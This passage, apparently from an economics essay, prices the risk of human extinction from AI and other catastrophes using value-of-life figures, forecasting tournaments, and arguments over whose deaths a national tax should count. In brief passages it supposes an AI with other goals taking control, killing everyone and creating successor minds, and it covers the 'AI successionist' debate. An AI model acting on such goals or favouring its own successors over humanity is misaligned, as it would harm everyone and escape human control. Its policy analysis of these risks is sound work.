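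Some groups saw a different version. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct, and a fourth promised survivors a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the percentage who thought the gap between the 80% catastrophe and extinction was the greater one:

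| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about how most people judge human extinction. The researchers conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term unless something prompts them to consider it. Replications with American and Oxford samples mostly agreed with the British study, although the effect of sterilization was not statistically significant in the United States.

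The results are weaker evidence about population ethics than they seem. The basic version doesn't mention recovery, so someone who expects that survivors of a catastrophe that kills 80% of people would never rebuild could accept the total view and still choose the first gap. The version with the very good future specifies full recovery as well as happiness, so part of the jump may come from respondents expecting recovery rather than from a change in their moral views.

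*Population ethical intuitions* tests these moral views more directly, in nine experiments with 5,776 people. Participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They cared about both total and average well-being, and some preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if that raised the average. Prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the greater total. Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, in which only 15% of people held the strict asymmetry.

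Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, extended the research to China but did not repeat Parfit's comparison. About 70% of participants in both countries thought extinction within a century would be bad, and between 6% and 9% thought it would be good. In one American sample, the median person wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction. In another, people ranked prevention sixth out of eight priorities, below healthcare and law and order. These answers are too inconsistent to supply a dollar figure. The researchers also taught some participants to multiply the probability of a harm by its size, but this didn't change their priorities.

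The survey does show that people have reasons to preserve humanity besides the number of future lives. The reasons American participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do now, such as cancer research or writing novels, would lose its point if nobody came after them. An analyst can include such concerns even on a person-affecting view, because living people hold them. Suppose each American would pay $10,000 for the protection the policy gives them personally and another $100 so that humanity carries on. The extra payments come to $34 billion, or 1% of the $3.4 trillion they would pay for their own protection. VSL studies don't measure this extra amount, because they cover deaths that leave the rest of humanity alive.

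### Setting a price when the theories disagree

The easiest solution is to report separate figures, such as $82 trillion for people alive today and another figure for future people, with the view and discount rate behind the second figure stated next to it. This is often enough to judge a policy. For example, a policy that costs the world $10 trillion passes a cost-benefit test under most of the views above. But a corrective tax needs a single rate, so the official who sets it has to choose one view and one discount rate.

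One way to choose is to weight each theory by how likely it is to be right. Someone who gives the total view a 10% chance and the person-affecting view 90% would value the policy at about $100 quadrillion, nearly all of it from the theory they think is probably wrong. A small doubt can also make the policy's value negative, to about minus $18 trillion if the person-affecting view gets 99% and the remaining 1% goes to a critical level slightly above today's well-being. The method also assumes that a dollar of value means the same thing in each theory, and there is no agreed way to check that.

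Two alternatives keep the largest estimate from automatically determining the result. A government could divide its safety budget among the theories in proportion to their weights, so that if the total view has a 10% chance of being right, 10% of the money is spent according to it. This method works for dividing a budget but not for setting a tax. Or an official could use the weighted median, which is $82 trillion as long as the person-affecting view has more than half the weight, but would jump to $1 quintillion if the total view passed 50%.

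Tiny chances of vast value cause a separate problem, even for someone certain of the total view. If the future holds 10^24 lives in expectation, a project with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing extinction saves a billion lives on average, so it ranks above a program certain to save half a billion people. Most people find this absurd, and some theorists respond by ignoring probabilities below a threshold. But a policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing extinction is well above any sensible threshold, so its value doesn't change. A threshold also has the same flaw as Posner's low value for tiny risks, because a good policy would become worthless if it were split into small enough parts.

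A cap on the value of the future works better for pricing. If future people together can count for at most ten times as much as the living, the policy is worth no more than about $900 trillion. The drawback is that the size of the future stops mattering above the cap. Losing 99% of a 100-trillion-person future would count for nothing, because the remaining trillion people are more than enough to reach the cap. The factor of ten is also arbitrary, although an official defending it in public would at least be defending a number people can understand.

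Shulman and Thornley would avoid the choice by basing government policy on the living alone, partly because uncapped figures could justify extreme sacrifices.

### If AI systems live on

An AI that killed everyone might itself survive and create other AIs, whereas an asteroid that did so would leave no successors. Whether this reduces the loss became a public dispute in 2026. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes "AI successionists", who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, and a symposium they held in New York in September 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor". Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

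In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of Hendrycks's article, several commenters defend utilitarians. One argues that utilitarians have good reasons to want humans to survive, since AI systems may be incapable of well-being or may suffer. Another argues that an AI with the wrong goals would pursue those goals rather than anyone's happiness, so even people who want happy successors need to solve the problem of controlling AI first. A third responds that an AI could pursue its own well-being very effectively and still wipe people out.

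Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the term “AI successionism” because it leaves out a larger group. People in this group reject rule by alien machines but want to replace the human species with transformed versions of themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers.

The prospect of AI successors changes the damage figure only if future lives count. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI successors would match the people they replaced in number and quality of life, and a 50% chance that there would be no successors. On the total view, the policy's value falls from $1 quintillion to about $500 quadrillion. If the successors would suffer, the value rises above $1 quintillion. On the person-affecting view, it stays at $82 trillion, because the successors would exist only if the catastrophe happened, and their happiness can't make up for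 anyone's death.

Most of the 10^58 future lives in Bostrom's estimate are simulated minds running on computers. Anyone who counts those minds as a loss from extinction needs a reason not to count similar minds that an AI might create after killing everyone. One possible reason is that, if humanity survived, people would choose which minds to create and could try to give them good lives, while an AI with other goals might create none, or many that suffer.

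## Cost-benefit tests that count only people alive today

A government can set population ethics aside if preventing a catastrophe is worth the cost for people already alive. In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection about the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, Shulman and Thornley argue that it is. Using the methods that US agencies apply to road safety, they conclude that the government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all.

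### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risk estimates for the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war.

- Chance of at least one in a century, if the risks are independent: 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%.
- Chance per decade, at a constant rate: 1 − 0.83^(1/10) = 1.85%.
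- Chance that a given American is killed this way within ten years: 1.85% × 5/9 = 1.03%, because the catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people.

About 6% of Americans will die from other causes during the decade, which brings the last figure down to about 1%. Shulman and Thornley estimate that this is ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

The 17% is less reliable than it looks. Ord's figures for AI and pandemics cover events that permanently destroy humanity's potential, and an AI could do that by taking control, without killing 5 billion people. The nuclear figure assumes that smoke from burning cities would cause a worldwide famine, which some scientists doubt. Shulman himself expects a milder famine than the cited study predicts, though still with billions of deaths.

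They propose measures against these dangers for the next decade, including vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. The listed costs come to $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. That is about 0.14% of US output a year, far below the 1% that Jones recommends for AI alone.

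They assume that the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the same one in a thousand as in the running example. The benefit follows:

- Expected American deaths prevented: 330 million × 0.055% = 181,500.
- Value at $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the 2021 transportation guidance: $1.27 trillion.
- Present value if the benefit comes after ten years, at a 7% discount rate: $646 billion.

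About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, so the benefit to them is $517 billion, still more than the cost. In the running example, a reduction in risk of the same size is worth $3.4 trillion because the catastrophe kills everyone, each life is valued at $10 million and nothing is discounted.

Nearly every input is cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the risk reduction, which would raise the benefit to $3.2 trillion. If they also used a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit would be $8 trillion, 20 times the cost. But they have no evidence for either reduction. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but it is a guess, and the result depends on it as much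 as on the value of a life.

### The part due to AI

The chapter doesn't divide the 0.1 points among the three dangers. If each part of the package reduces risk in proportion to the size of the danger it addresses, the benefits are very uneven:

| Danger | Cost over ten years | Share of the risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $10 billion | 56% | $363 billion |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 27% | $177 billion |
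| Engineered pandemics | $300 billion | 16% | $105 billion |

On this split, the pandemic measures fail the test, and the package passes only because of the cheap AI and nuclear measures. Ord raised the general problem in an exchange with Thornley, arguing that if a package passes narrowly on average, its weaker parts probably fail. Shulman and Thornley have a good answer for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year, so they would pay for themselves even if they prevented nothing worse than Covid.

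The case for AI spending has the widest margin for error. $10 billion of AI safety work breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 1.5 in 100,000, which is about 0.15% of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies for the decade.

Newer estimates change that threshold without overturning the result. The table takes the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 answers for 2050 (1% if progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid), converts them to a constant rate per decade, and counts only the minimum death toll of 10%:

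| Estimate | AI risk per decade | Share of people killed | Share of the risk that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1.05% | 56% | 0.15% |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | 2.1% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 2026 panel, slow progress | 0.4% | 10% | 2.1% |

The panel's median expert also attributed about 67% of catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Ord's figures fall between these two. The much higher estimate in the University of Queensland's summary can't replace Ord's because it covers far smaller catastrophes.

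Timing could matter more than any of these differences. Ord's 10% is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of disaster if it arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months, both groups raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. If human-level AI were certain to arrive within ten years, Ord's 20% would apply to this decade, and the risk would be 19 times what Shulman and Thornley assume.

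### The overshoot objection

Shulman and Thornley have two objections to basing policy on the value of future generations. Many people reject the premise, and the argument "overshoots" by justifying far more sacrifice than its supporters usually ask for.

Using the previous sections' figures of 100 trillion future lives at $10 million each, with no discounting, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $1 quadrillion. Halving every American's income for ten years would cost about $145 trillion, so a policy that did this to achieve that reduction would pass the cost-benefit test, with benefits nearly seven times its costs.

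Shulman and Thornley give less extreme examples. A government could pay scientists large salaries to avoid any technology with even a tiny risk, or build underground colonies whose permanent residents train to restart civilization. It would pay for this by raising taxes and cutting Social Security, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and stay in office.

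Ord disagrees, arguing that a person can value everyone equally, whenever they live, and still think there are limits to what a government may force some people to give up for others. Most people who believe that foreigners matter as much as their neighbors don't conclude that the state should take half their income for foreign aid. Many moral views also treat extinction as especially bad without adding up future lives, for example because each generation owes something to the ones that built what it inherited. Valuing future people equally also doesn't require ignoring what voters will accept. In his book, Ord suggested raising the world's spending on these risks at least a hundredfold, from under 0.001% of world output, with 1% as a possible long-term target.

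Thornley replies that the objection applies only to the argument from the number of future lives, and that a government can't use the alternatives to decide how much risk a measure must remove per $1 billion to be worth funding. The second point matters more for pricing. Ord is right that valuing future people doesn't commit anyone to ruinous policies, but a limit on sacrifice only caps the budget and, unlike the VSL, can't be used to set the rate of a corrective tax.

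### What living people would pay for humanity's future

Some measures would greatly improve humanity's chances of survival but do little for people alive today. The main example is a refuge, a large shelter where a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and then rebuild. A refuge would save almost none of the current population, so it has almost no value in an ordinary cost-benefit test.

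Shulman and Thornley propose counting altruistic willingness to pay, the amount living people would give up for their moral commitments. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein had already argued that agencies should include it, and there are precedents. When the Justice Department set rules on building access, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do.

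Economists often leave out what people would pay to benefit others, because people who care about others also care about the costs those others bear. If Ann values Bob's cleaner air but also minds that Bob pays for it, counting only the value she places on his cleaner air makes the policy look too good. Shulman and Thornley reply that future people won't pay for today's refuges, so counting what people today would pay to benefit them doesn't ignore a cost of this kind.

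If each American paid $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. No survey supports the $5 figure. Shulman and Thornley rely on the survey experiments from the previous section, in which people's answers cost them no money. The sum is tiny next to the value of future lives on the total view. Ten years of these payments come to about $17 billion, or half a percent of the running example's $3.4 trillion.

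Shulman and Thornley want people who care about the long-term future to raise this figure through persuasion and commit to not pushing governments beyond it. They expect that commitment to reassure voters who fear such people would sacrifice people alive today. Ord thinks this leaves too little room for political leadership, because elected officials are sometimes right to act before the public agrees with them, as some did in ending slavery.

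### Whether it removes almost as much risk

Shulman and Thornley claim that a government that funded everything justified by this test would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by almost as much as one that put overwhelming weight on future generations. They think the most effective measures already pass the test, and that each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

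Whether this makes the two policies nearly equal depends on how fast the returns fall. Suppose the country now spends $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, and each tenfold increase removes a fifth of the risk that remains. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, eliminating the decade's AI risk is worth $6.8 trillion to Americans. Spending is then worthwhile up to about $37 billion a year, which removes 44% of the risk. Spending a hundred times as much, or 13% of US output, would remove 64%. A government using the test that leaves out future generations would therefore get about two-thirds of that reduction for a hundredth of the money, but only if it funded everything that passed. The $10 billion in the package, or $1 billion a year, would remove 20%.

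The claim is weaker if the most effective measures are expensive, and slowing AI down is the obvious candidate. By the earlier calculation from Jones's model, a year's delay may have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.65 percentage points to be worth it for people alive today. If the delay would lower it by 0.5 points and nothing cheaper would do the same, a government that counted only the living would reject the delay, while one that gave full weight to 100 trillion future people would accept it.

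The cost-benefit case is also weaker outside the United States. Ord notes that Britain has about a fifth as many people and a much lower VSL, around £2 million. The $400 billion package would be worth only about $50 billion to Britain, so it would have to share the cost with other countries.

### Estimates from a forecasting tournament

Shulman and Thornley rely on one philosopher's risk estimates. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* instead applies their method to forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over several months in 2022, 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in the risks, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events.

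Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed widely about the risk from AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.73% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2050, and a 0.03% chance of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median AI expert gave 5% and 1.1%.

The table shows the value to the United States of cutting each risk by 1% of its starting level, for example from 5% to 4.95%, using a VSL of $7 million and a 3% discount rate. The values based on superforecasters' forecasts come from the post. The values for AI experts are scaled up from these in line with the experts' higher forecasts.

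| Risk cut by 1% of its level | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | $0.2 billion | $8.4 billion | $5.9 billion |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | $7 billion | $58 billion | $33 billion |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | $0.02 billion | $3.4 billion | $10.5 billion |
| AI extinction, AI experts | $4 billion | $125 billion | $83 billion |
| Nuclear catastrophe | $9.7 billion | $21 billion | $11 billion |
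| Catastrophe from any cause | $16.5 billion | $44.2 billion | $24.9 billion |
| Extinction from any cause | $1.9 billion | $34.5 billion | $27.5 billion |

Several values are lower for 2100 than for 2050, even though the risk is higher, because the post treats all the deaths as happening in the last year of each period and discounts them accordingly. For the same reason, the columns can't be added together.

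The values in the catastrophe rows are also too low. Every extinction is a catastrophe, so preventing extinction can't be worth more than preventing all catastrophes, yet several of the table's entries value it more highly. This is because the post assumes that every catastrophe kills exactly 10% of people, the minimum. Counting extinctions in full and other catastrophes at 10% raises the superforecasters' AI figure for 2100 from $5.9 billion to about $15 billion.

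The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, so the policy in the running example could not lower it by 0.1 percentage points. To achieve that reduction by 2100, it would have to remove more than a quarter of the risk they forecast. On the experts' forecasts, it would have to remove about a tenth of the risk by 2050, which is hard but conceivable.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, so the tournament's record so far doesn't show which group to believe. But both underestimated AI progress. That favors the higher rows, because the 2026 panel's answers are close to the tournament's AI experts' for rapid progress and to the superforecasters' for slow progress.

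Even the low rows of the table can justify more spending than there was at the time of the tournament. A value of $8.4 billion for removing 1% of the risk of an AI catastrophe comes to $300 million a year over 28 years, whereas Ord estimated that the whole world spent $10–50 million on existential risk from AI in 2020. By contrast, the United States spent about $7 billion (in 2023 dollars) on reducing nuclear threats in 2008, but removing 1% of that risk is worth only $750 million a year. On this measure, the nuclear spending was worth it only if it removed around a tenth of the risk or brought other benefits.

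### Saving lives more cheaply through global health

The strongest practical objection to all these budgets is that the same money could save more lives elsewhere. Shulman and Thornley's package prevents 5 million expected deaths worldwide, for $80,000 each. The aid charities mentioned earlier save a life for about $5,000, with far less doubt about whether the money works. Even if the package lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, it costs $16,000 per life.

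The AI part does better. To match the charities, its $10 billion has to save 2 million expected lives, which means lowering the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.04 percentage points. That reduction is about 4% of the decade's AI risk on Ord's estimate, and about 26 times what the American cost-benefit test requires. On the 2026 panel's figures, with the minimum death toll, the $10 billion would have to remove 12% of the risk if progress is rapid and 60% if it is slow.

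A government could still be right to spend the money, because the spending can be worth its cost to Americans, and almost no domestic safety rule could save lives for $5,000 each. The charities can also save lives at that price only up to a limited amount of giving. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so $3 billion a year would save all of them if each life cost $5,000. In practice, the last lives would cost much more than the first.

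The objection is stronger for a donor who can send money anywhere, values all living people equally and gives no weight to future generations. That donor should prefer bed nets unless there is good reason to think that $10 billion would remove several percent of the risk from AI. Nobody has yet measured how much it would remove.

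## Counting deaths at home or worldwide in a national tax

A country that taxes AI companies for the risk of extinction has to decide whose deaths the tax covers. Economists call this issue standing, which means whose gains and losses a cost-benefit analysis counts. Standing hardly matters for a seat-belt rule, which mostly protects people in the country that makes it, but it matters a great deal for extinction because 96% of the people who would die live outside the United States.

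The policy in the running example is worth $3.4 trillion if only Americans have standing. It is worth $82 trillion if everyone does and each life counts at $10 million. Scaling each country's VSL to its income gives a figure in between. If a VSL is always the same multiple of income, the calculation needs only the size of the world economy:

- VSL in years of output: $10 million ÷ $85,000 = about 118.
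- US output: 340 million × $85,000 = $28.9 trillion.
- World output, if the United States produces 23% of it: $28.9 trillion ÷ 0.23 = $126 trillion.
- Value of all lives: 118 × $126 trillion = about $14.8 quadrillion.
- Value of the policy: a thousandth of that, or about $15 trillion.

People outside the United States then count at $1.45 million each on average. US officials used the 23% share for carbon in 2010. The current share is nearer 26%, which gives $13 trillion. After adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, it is about 15%, which gives $23 trillion.

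| Who counts | Value of the policy | Tax per one-in-a-million chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Americans only | $3.4 trillion | $3.4 billion |
| Everyone, scaled to income | $15 trillion | $15 billion |
| Everyone, at the US value | $82 trillion | $82 billion |

### Equal values or values scaled to income

Official US carbon estimates have used values of a statistical life scaled by income. In *Think Global*, a defense of global counting in climate policy, Howard and Schwartz (2017) illustrate the effect with a ten-in-a-million risk of death facing a million people. Removing that risk is worth $90 million if the people live in the United States, $40 million in Canada and $0.9 million in India. Each case prevents ten expected deaths, so an Indian life is valued at $90,000, a hundredth of the value of an American one. At that value, the policy in the running example would be worth about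 $130 billion to India, although it would prevent over four times as many expected deaths there as in the United States.

Scaling the value of a life to income makes sense if Indians pay for the policy themselves. At $90,000 per life, a one-in-a-thousand reduction in the risk of death is worth $90 to each person. At $10 million per life, it is worth $10,000, which is several years' income for the average Indian. A government that charged people that much would ruin them for a benefit they would not buy at that price.

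A tax on companies in rich countries is different, because the people it protects don't pay it. Indians would pay little for safety because they have little money, but this tax wouldn't take any of it. If the tax were based on $90,000 per Indian life, a company in California could endanger an Indian for a hundredth of what it pays to endanger an American. Someone who favors scaling could answer that an Indian would probably accept about $90 to bear the risk, since for small risks the compensation people demand is close to what they would pay to avoid them. But nobody offers Indians the $90, and the revenue from an American tax goes to the US Treasury.

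Some economists would correct for income with equity weights, which count a dollar for more when a poorer person loses it. With logarithmic utility, someone with a seventh of the average American's income gets seven times the weight. This cancels the scaling by income, so each life counts at $10 million again. With a risk aversion of 2, the weight is nearly 50, and the average foreign life would count as much as about seven American lives. Anyone who thinks all deaths are equally bad would do better to set equal values directly.

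The government working group behind the US carbon figures rejected equity weights, partly because cutting emissions also costs poor countries money. Gayer and Viscusi (2016), in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits in U.S. Regulatory Analyses*, call this reasoning inconsistent because Americans bear the costs of US rules. They oppose global counting, but their point also supports valuing lives equally in a tax on American companies, if the tax counts foreign deaths at all.

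A tax that slows AI would also delay cures and cheaper services for the poor, who may have the most to gain from faster growth. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) finds that accounting for global inequality raises the best uniform carbon price by only 15%. One likely reason is that poor countries suffer more from warming but also find a carbon price harder to pay. An analyst who gives extra weight to poor people's deaths should give the same weight to what they lose from slower AI.

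### What US administrations have counted

Carbon dioxide is the closest precedent, because a ton does the same damage wherever somebody emits it. In 2010 the Obama administration adopted a global figure for the damage per ton, which later rose to about $40. Its working group estimated that 7–10% of the damage would fall on the US, based on a climate model, or 23%, based on the US share of world output. It called the range "approximate, provisional, and highly speculative". *Which Social Cost of Carbon?* (Kotchen 2018) puts the US share of a $40 global figure at $4.24.

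*Climate Change Cosmopolitanism* (Sunstein 2021) recounts that Donald Trump chose the domestic number and Joe Biden returned to the global one. Trump's number was between $1 and $7 a ton, depending on the discount rate. Biden's was $51 at first, and the EPA raised it to $190 in 2023.

This choice can decide whether a rule passes. In 2014 the EPA estimated that limits on carbon from power plants would bring $30 billion of climate benefits in 2030. Gayer and Viscusi calculate that only $2.1–6.9 billion would go to Americans, less than the $7.3 billion cost, though the EPA also expected large benefits from cleaner air. In 2015 the US Forest Service found that new coal mines on federal land were acceptable if it counted only damage to Americans, but that blocking them might be better if it counted damage worldwide.

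The general rule is in the White House's Circular A-4, whose 2003 version tells agencies to focus on effects on "citizens and residents of the United States" and to report effects abroad separately. The 2023 version allowed agencies to count effects on noncitizens abroad in some cases. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the 2023 version recommended that agencies doing a global analysis also do a domestic one, unless they could not reasonably separate the two.

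Under the 2003 rule, which a 2025 executive order reinstated, an agency would put the benefit of the policy in the running example at $3.4 trillion. It could separately report the benefit to people abroad, which is $79 trillion, or $11 trillion if the values are scaled to income.

Circular A-4 applies to agencies writing regulations, but only Congress can create a federal tax. If Congress taxed AI risk, it could decide for itself whose deaths to count.

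### The case for counting only residents

Gayer and Viscusi argue that standing should go to the people of the jurisdiction that bears the cost. A state deciding whether to clean up a river counts the benefits to its own citizens. If the cleanup also helps people downstream in other states, the federal government can give the state a reason to do more by paying part of the cost, but no world government pays the United States to protect foreigners.

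Gayer and Viscusi also find this principle throughout American law. The executive order that has governed regulatory review since 1993 says the regulatory system should work for the American people. When the EPA restricted asbestos products in 1989, it left out the losses to Canada, and a federal appeals court ruled that it did not have to count them. The settlement over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill covered only damage to American resources. They warn that giving foreigners equal weight in every policy would move resources away from the priorities of the citizens who pay for them.

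Others read the law differently. Legal Planet's *Whose Benefits Count?* (2014) defends the EPA's decision to count climate damage abroad. Howard and Schwartz cite a section of the Clean Air Act on pollution that endangers other countries, and a 2016 appeals court ruling that accepted the global carbon figure. But a tax on AI would need its own statute, so the wording of environmental laws can't determine whose deaths it should count.

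The democratic argument is more relevant to AI. It is persuasive when a government spends money to help foreigners, because voters can reasonably refuse to fund benefits for people who contribute nothing. It is less persuasive when a domestic company endangers foreigners, who had no vote on whether to allow it. In *Climate Justice in Theory and Practice*, excerpted by Porchlight Books, Sunstein argues that a nation that harms another should take that harm into account. A corrective tax is supposed to do this, but one that leaves out 96% of the victims corrects only a small part of the problem.

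### The case for counting everyone

Counting harm worldwide can also serve a country's own interests. The United States gains when other countries cut their emissions, and Howard and Schwartz estimate that foreign climate policies brought it $60–231 billion in benefits over about five years. They argue that other governments are more likely to consider harm to Americans if the United States considers harm to their citizens.

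Kotchen's model shows how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose each ton of carbon does *a* dollars of damage to a country, and the country expects others to cut *g* tons for every ton it cuts. The price that serves its own interest is

a × (1 + g)

If *a* is $4.24, the United States should charge the full $40 only if each ton it cuts leads other countries to cut about 8.4 tons. Gayer and Viscusi see no evidence for a response that large, and note that some countries might do less if the United States did more. *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of the draft 2023 circular, also recommends keeping the main analysis domestic, because nobody can be sure that other countries will reach agreements and comply with them.

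Reciprocity is an even weaker justification for a full global price for AI. If every life is given the same dollar value, the damage to everyone is 24 times the damage to Americans, so other countries would have to remove 23 units of risk for each unit removed in the United States. They can't do that if American companies create much of the risk. If those companies create half of it and other countries match every American reduction, *g* is 1, and the self-interested tax is $6.8 billion per one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Raising the tax to the full global price of $82 billion requires a moral reason to care about foreigners.

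Howard and Schwartz add that harm abroad spills over into the United States. When floods hit Thailand's hard-drive factories in 2011, Americans paid more for computers and cameras. Spillovers would matter in an AI catastrophe that killed many people abroad and left the United States mostly intact, but they would not raise the cost of extinction, because the $3.4 trillion already includes the deaths of all Americans.

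Americans also care about people in other countries. Counting that concern doesn't give foreigners standing, because the analyst still counts only what Americans would pay. Gayer and Viscusi accept that such concern could justify giving foreigners a fraction of full weight. There are 23 foreigners for every American, so counting a foreign death as 1% of an American one would add $790 billion to the value of the policy in the running example, and counting it as just over 4% would double that value. But $790 billion is $2,300 per American, nearly a quarter of what each would pay for their own protection, and no survey shows that they would pay that much.

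Most economists seem to support counting carbon's damages worldwide, according to Resources' *Global Benefit–Cost Analysis in US Climate Policy*. *Climate Damages, Globalism, and Federal Regulation* recommends using the global and domestic figures separately, so that Americans can see how much of the benefit goes to them. That works well for judging a regulation, but a tax needs a single rate.

### Two countries that each tax only their own deaths

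Preventing human extinction protects every country, so each country benefits from the others' caution and is tempted to leave the expensive measures to them.

In a simple example, two identical countries each have 500 million people, a VSL of $10 million and one AI company. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction causes $5 billion of expected damage to each country, or $10 billion in total. Each company starts by creating a risk of 120 in a million. Removing the first one-in-a-million of risk costs almost nothing, but each further one costs more, rising steadily to $5 billion for the 50th and $10 billion for the 100th. Each company reduces its risk as long as doing so is cheaper than paying the tax.

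- If each country taxes only its own expected deaths, the rate is $5 billion. Each company removes 50 in a million, and the total risk falls from 240 to 140 in a million.
- If each country counts everyone's deaths, the rate is $10 billion. Each company removes 100 in a million, and the total risk falls to 40 in a million.

The domestic taxes therefore leave an extra 100 in a million of risk. Removing it would be worth $1 trillion to the two countries and would cost their companies $750 billion. Neither country will do it alone, as its gains from safety minus its own company's costs show:

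| This country's tax covers | Other country taxes only its own deaths | Other country taxes everyone's deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own deaths | $375 billion | $625 billion |
| Everyone's deaths | $250 billion | $500 billion |

Each country is $125 billion better off if its tax counts only its own deaths, whatever the other country does. Yet both would be better off if both counted deaths in both countries than if neither did. With ten equal countries instead of two, each would charge a tenth of the full rate if it counted only its own deaths.

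Kotchen shows that countries can still cooperate if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and one country's cheating ends cooperation for good. The cheater gains $125 billion once and then loses $125 billion every year after, so a country benefits from cheating only if it values next year's money at less than half of this year's. A trade penalty of more than $125 billion would deter cheating even if countries faced the choice only once. Kotchen mentions Nordhaus's proposal for a "climate club" that would impose trade penalties on nonmembers.

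Both solutions are harder to apply to AI. Governments can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, but they have no comparable way to measure the risk from its AI companies. The danger may also come from a single transition to very powerful AI, leaving no later chance to punish a country that cheated.

### Free-riding, and the United States and China

Chevalier sees free-riding already in asteroid defense, where the United States and Europe do nearly all the spending and other countries contribute almost nothing. She also says the two cooperate well. Europe's Hera mission will inspect the asteroid that NASA deflected, and NASA has appointed American scientists to take part.

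When other countries free-ride on American research, Americans still get the safety they paid for, but some projects worth doing for the world fail a national cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by one in a thousand. On their cautious assumptions, this is worth $646 billion to Americans, too little to justify the United States paying for it alone. If all countries shared the cost in proportion to income, the American share would be about $230 billion, and the measure would easily pass.

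The most advanced AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, so an agreement between two governments can cover most of the risk. That makes it easier to reach than a climate agreement, which needs dozens. The two countries' citizens account for about a fifth of the global loss if every life is valued equally, and nearly two-fifths if values scale with income. Their taxes would therefore be well below the global rate even if each government counted the other's citizens as well as its own.

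The value assigned to each life also affects which country has more reason to act. China has four times as many people as the United States, so if both countries use the same value per life, a tax counting only domestic deaths would be about $14 billion per one-in-a-million chance of extinction in China, compared with $3.4 billion in the United States. If the value is scaled to income, China's tax would be only about $2.2 billion.

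Nearly 6.5 billion people live in neither country, and most of their governments have no leading AI company to tax, although their citizens face the same risk. In Kotchen's model, countries that suffer a lot from emissions but have little to cut prefer a worldwide emissions price above the efficient one, because others do most of the cutting. Countries without AI companies might want a very high tax for the same reason, though they would also lose some of the benefits of AI.

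### Whether a tax would move development abroad

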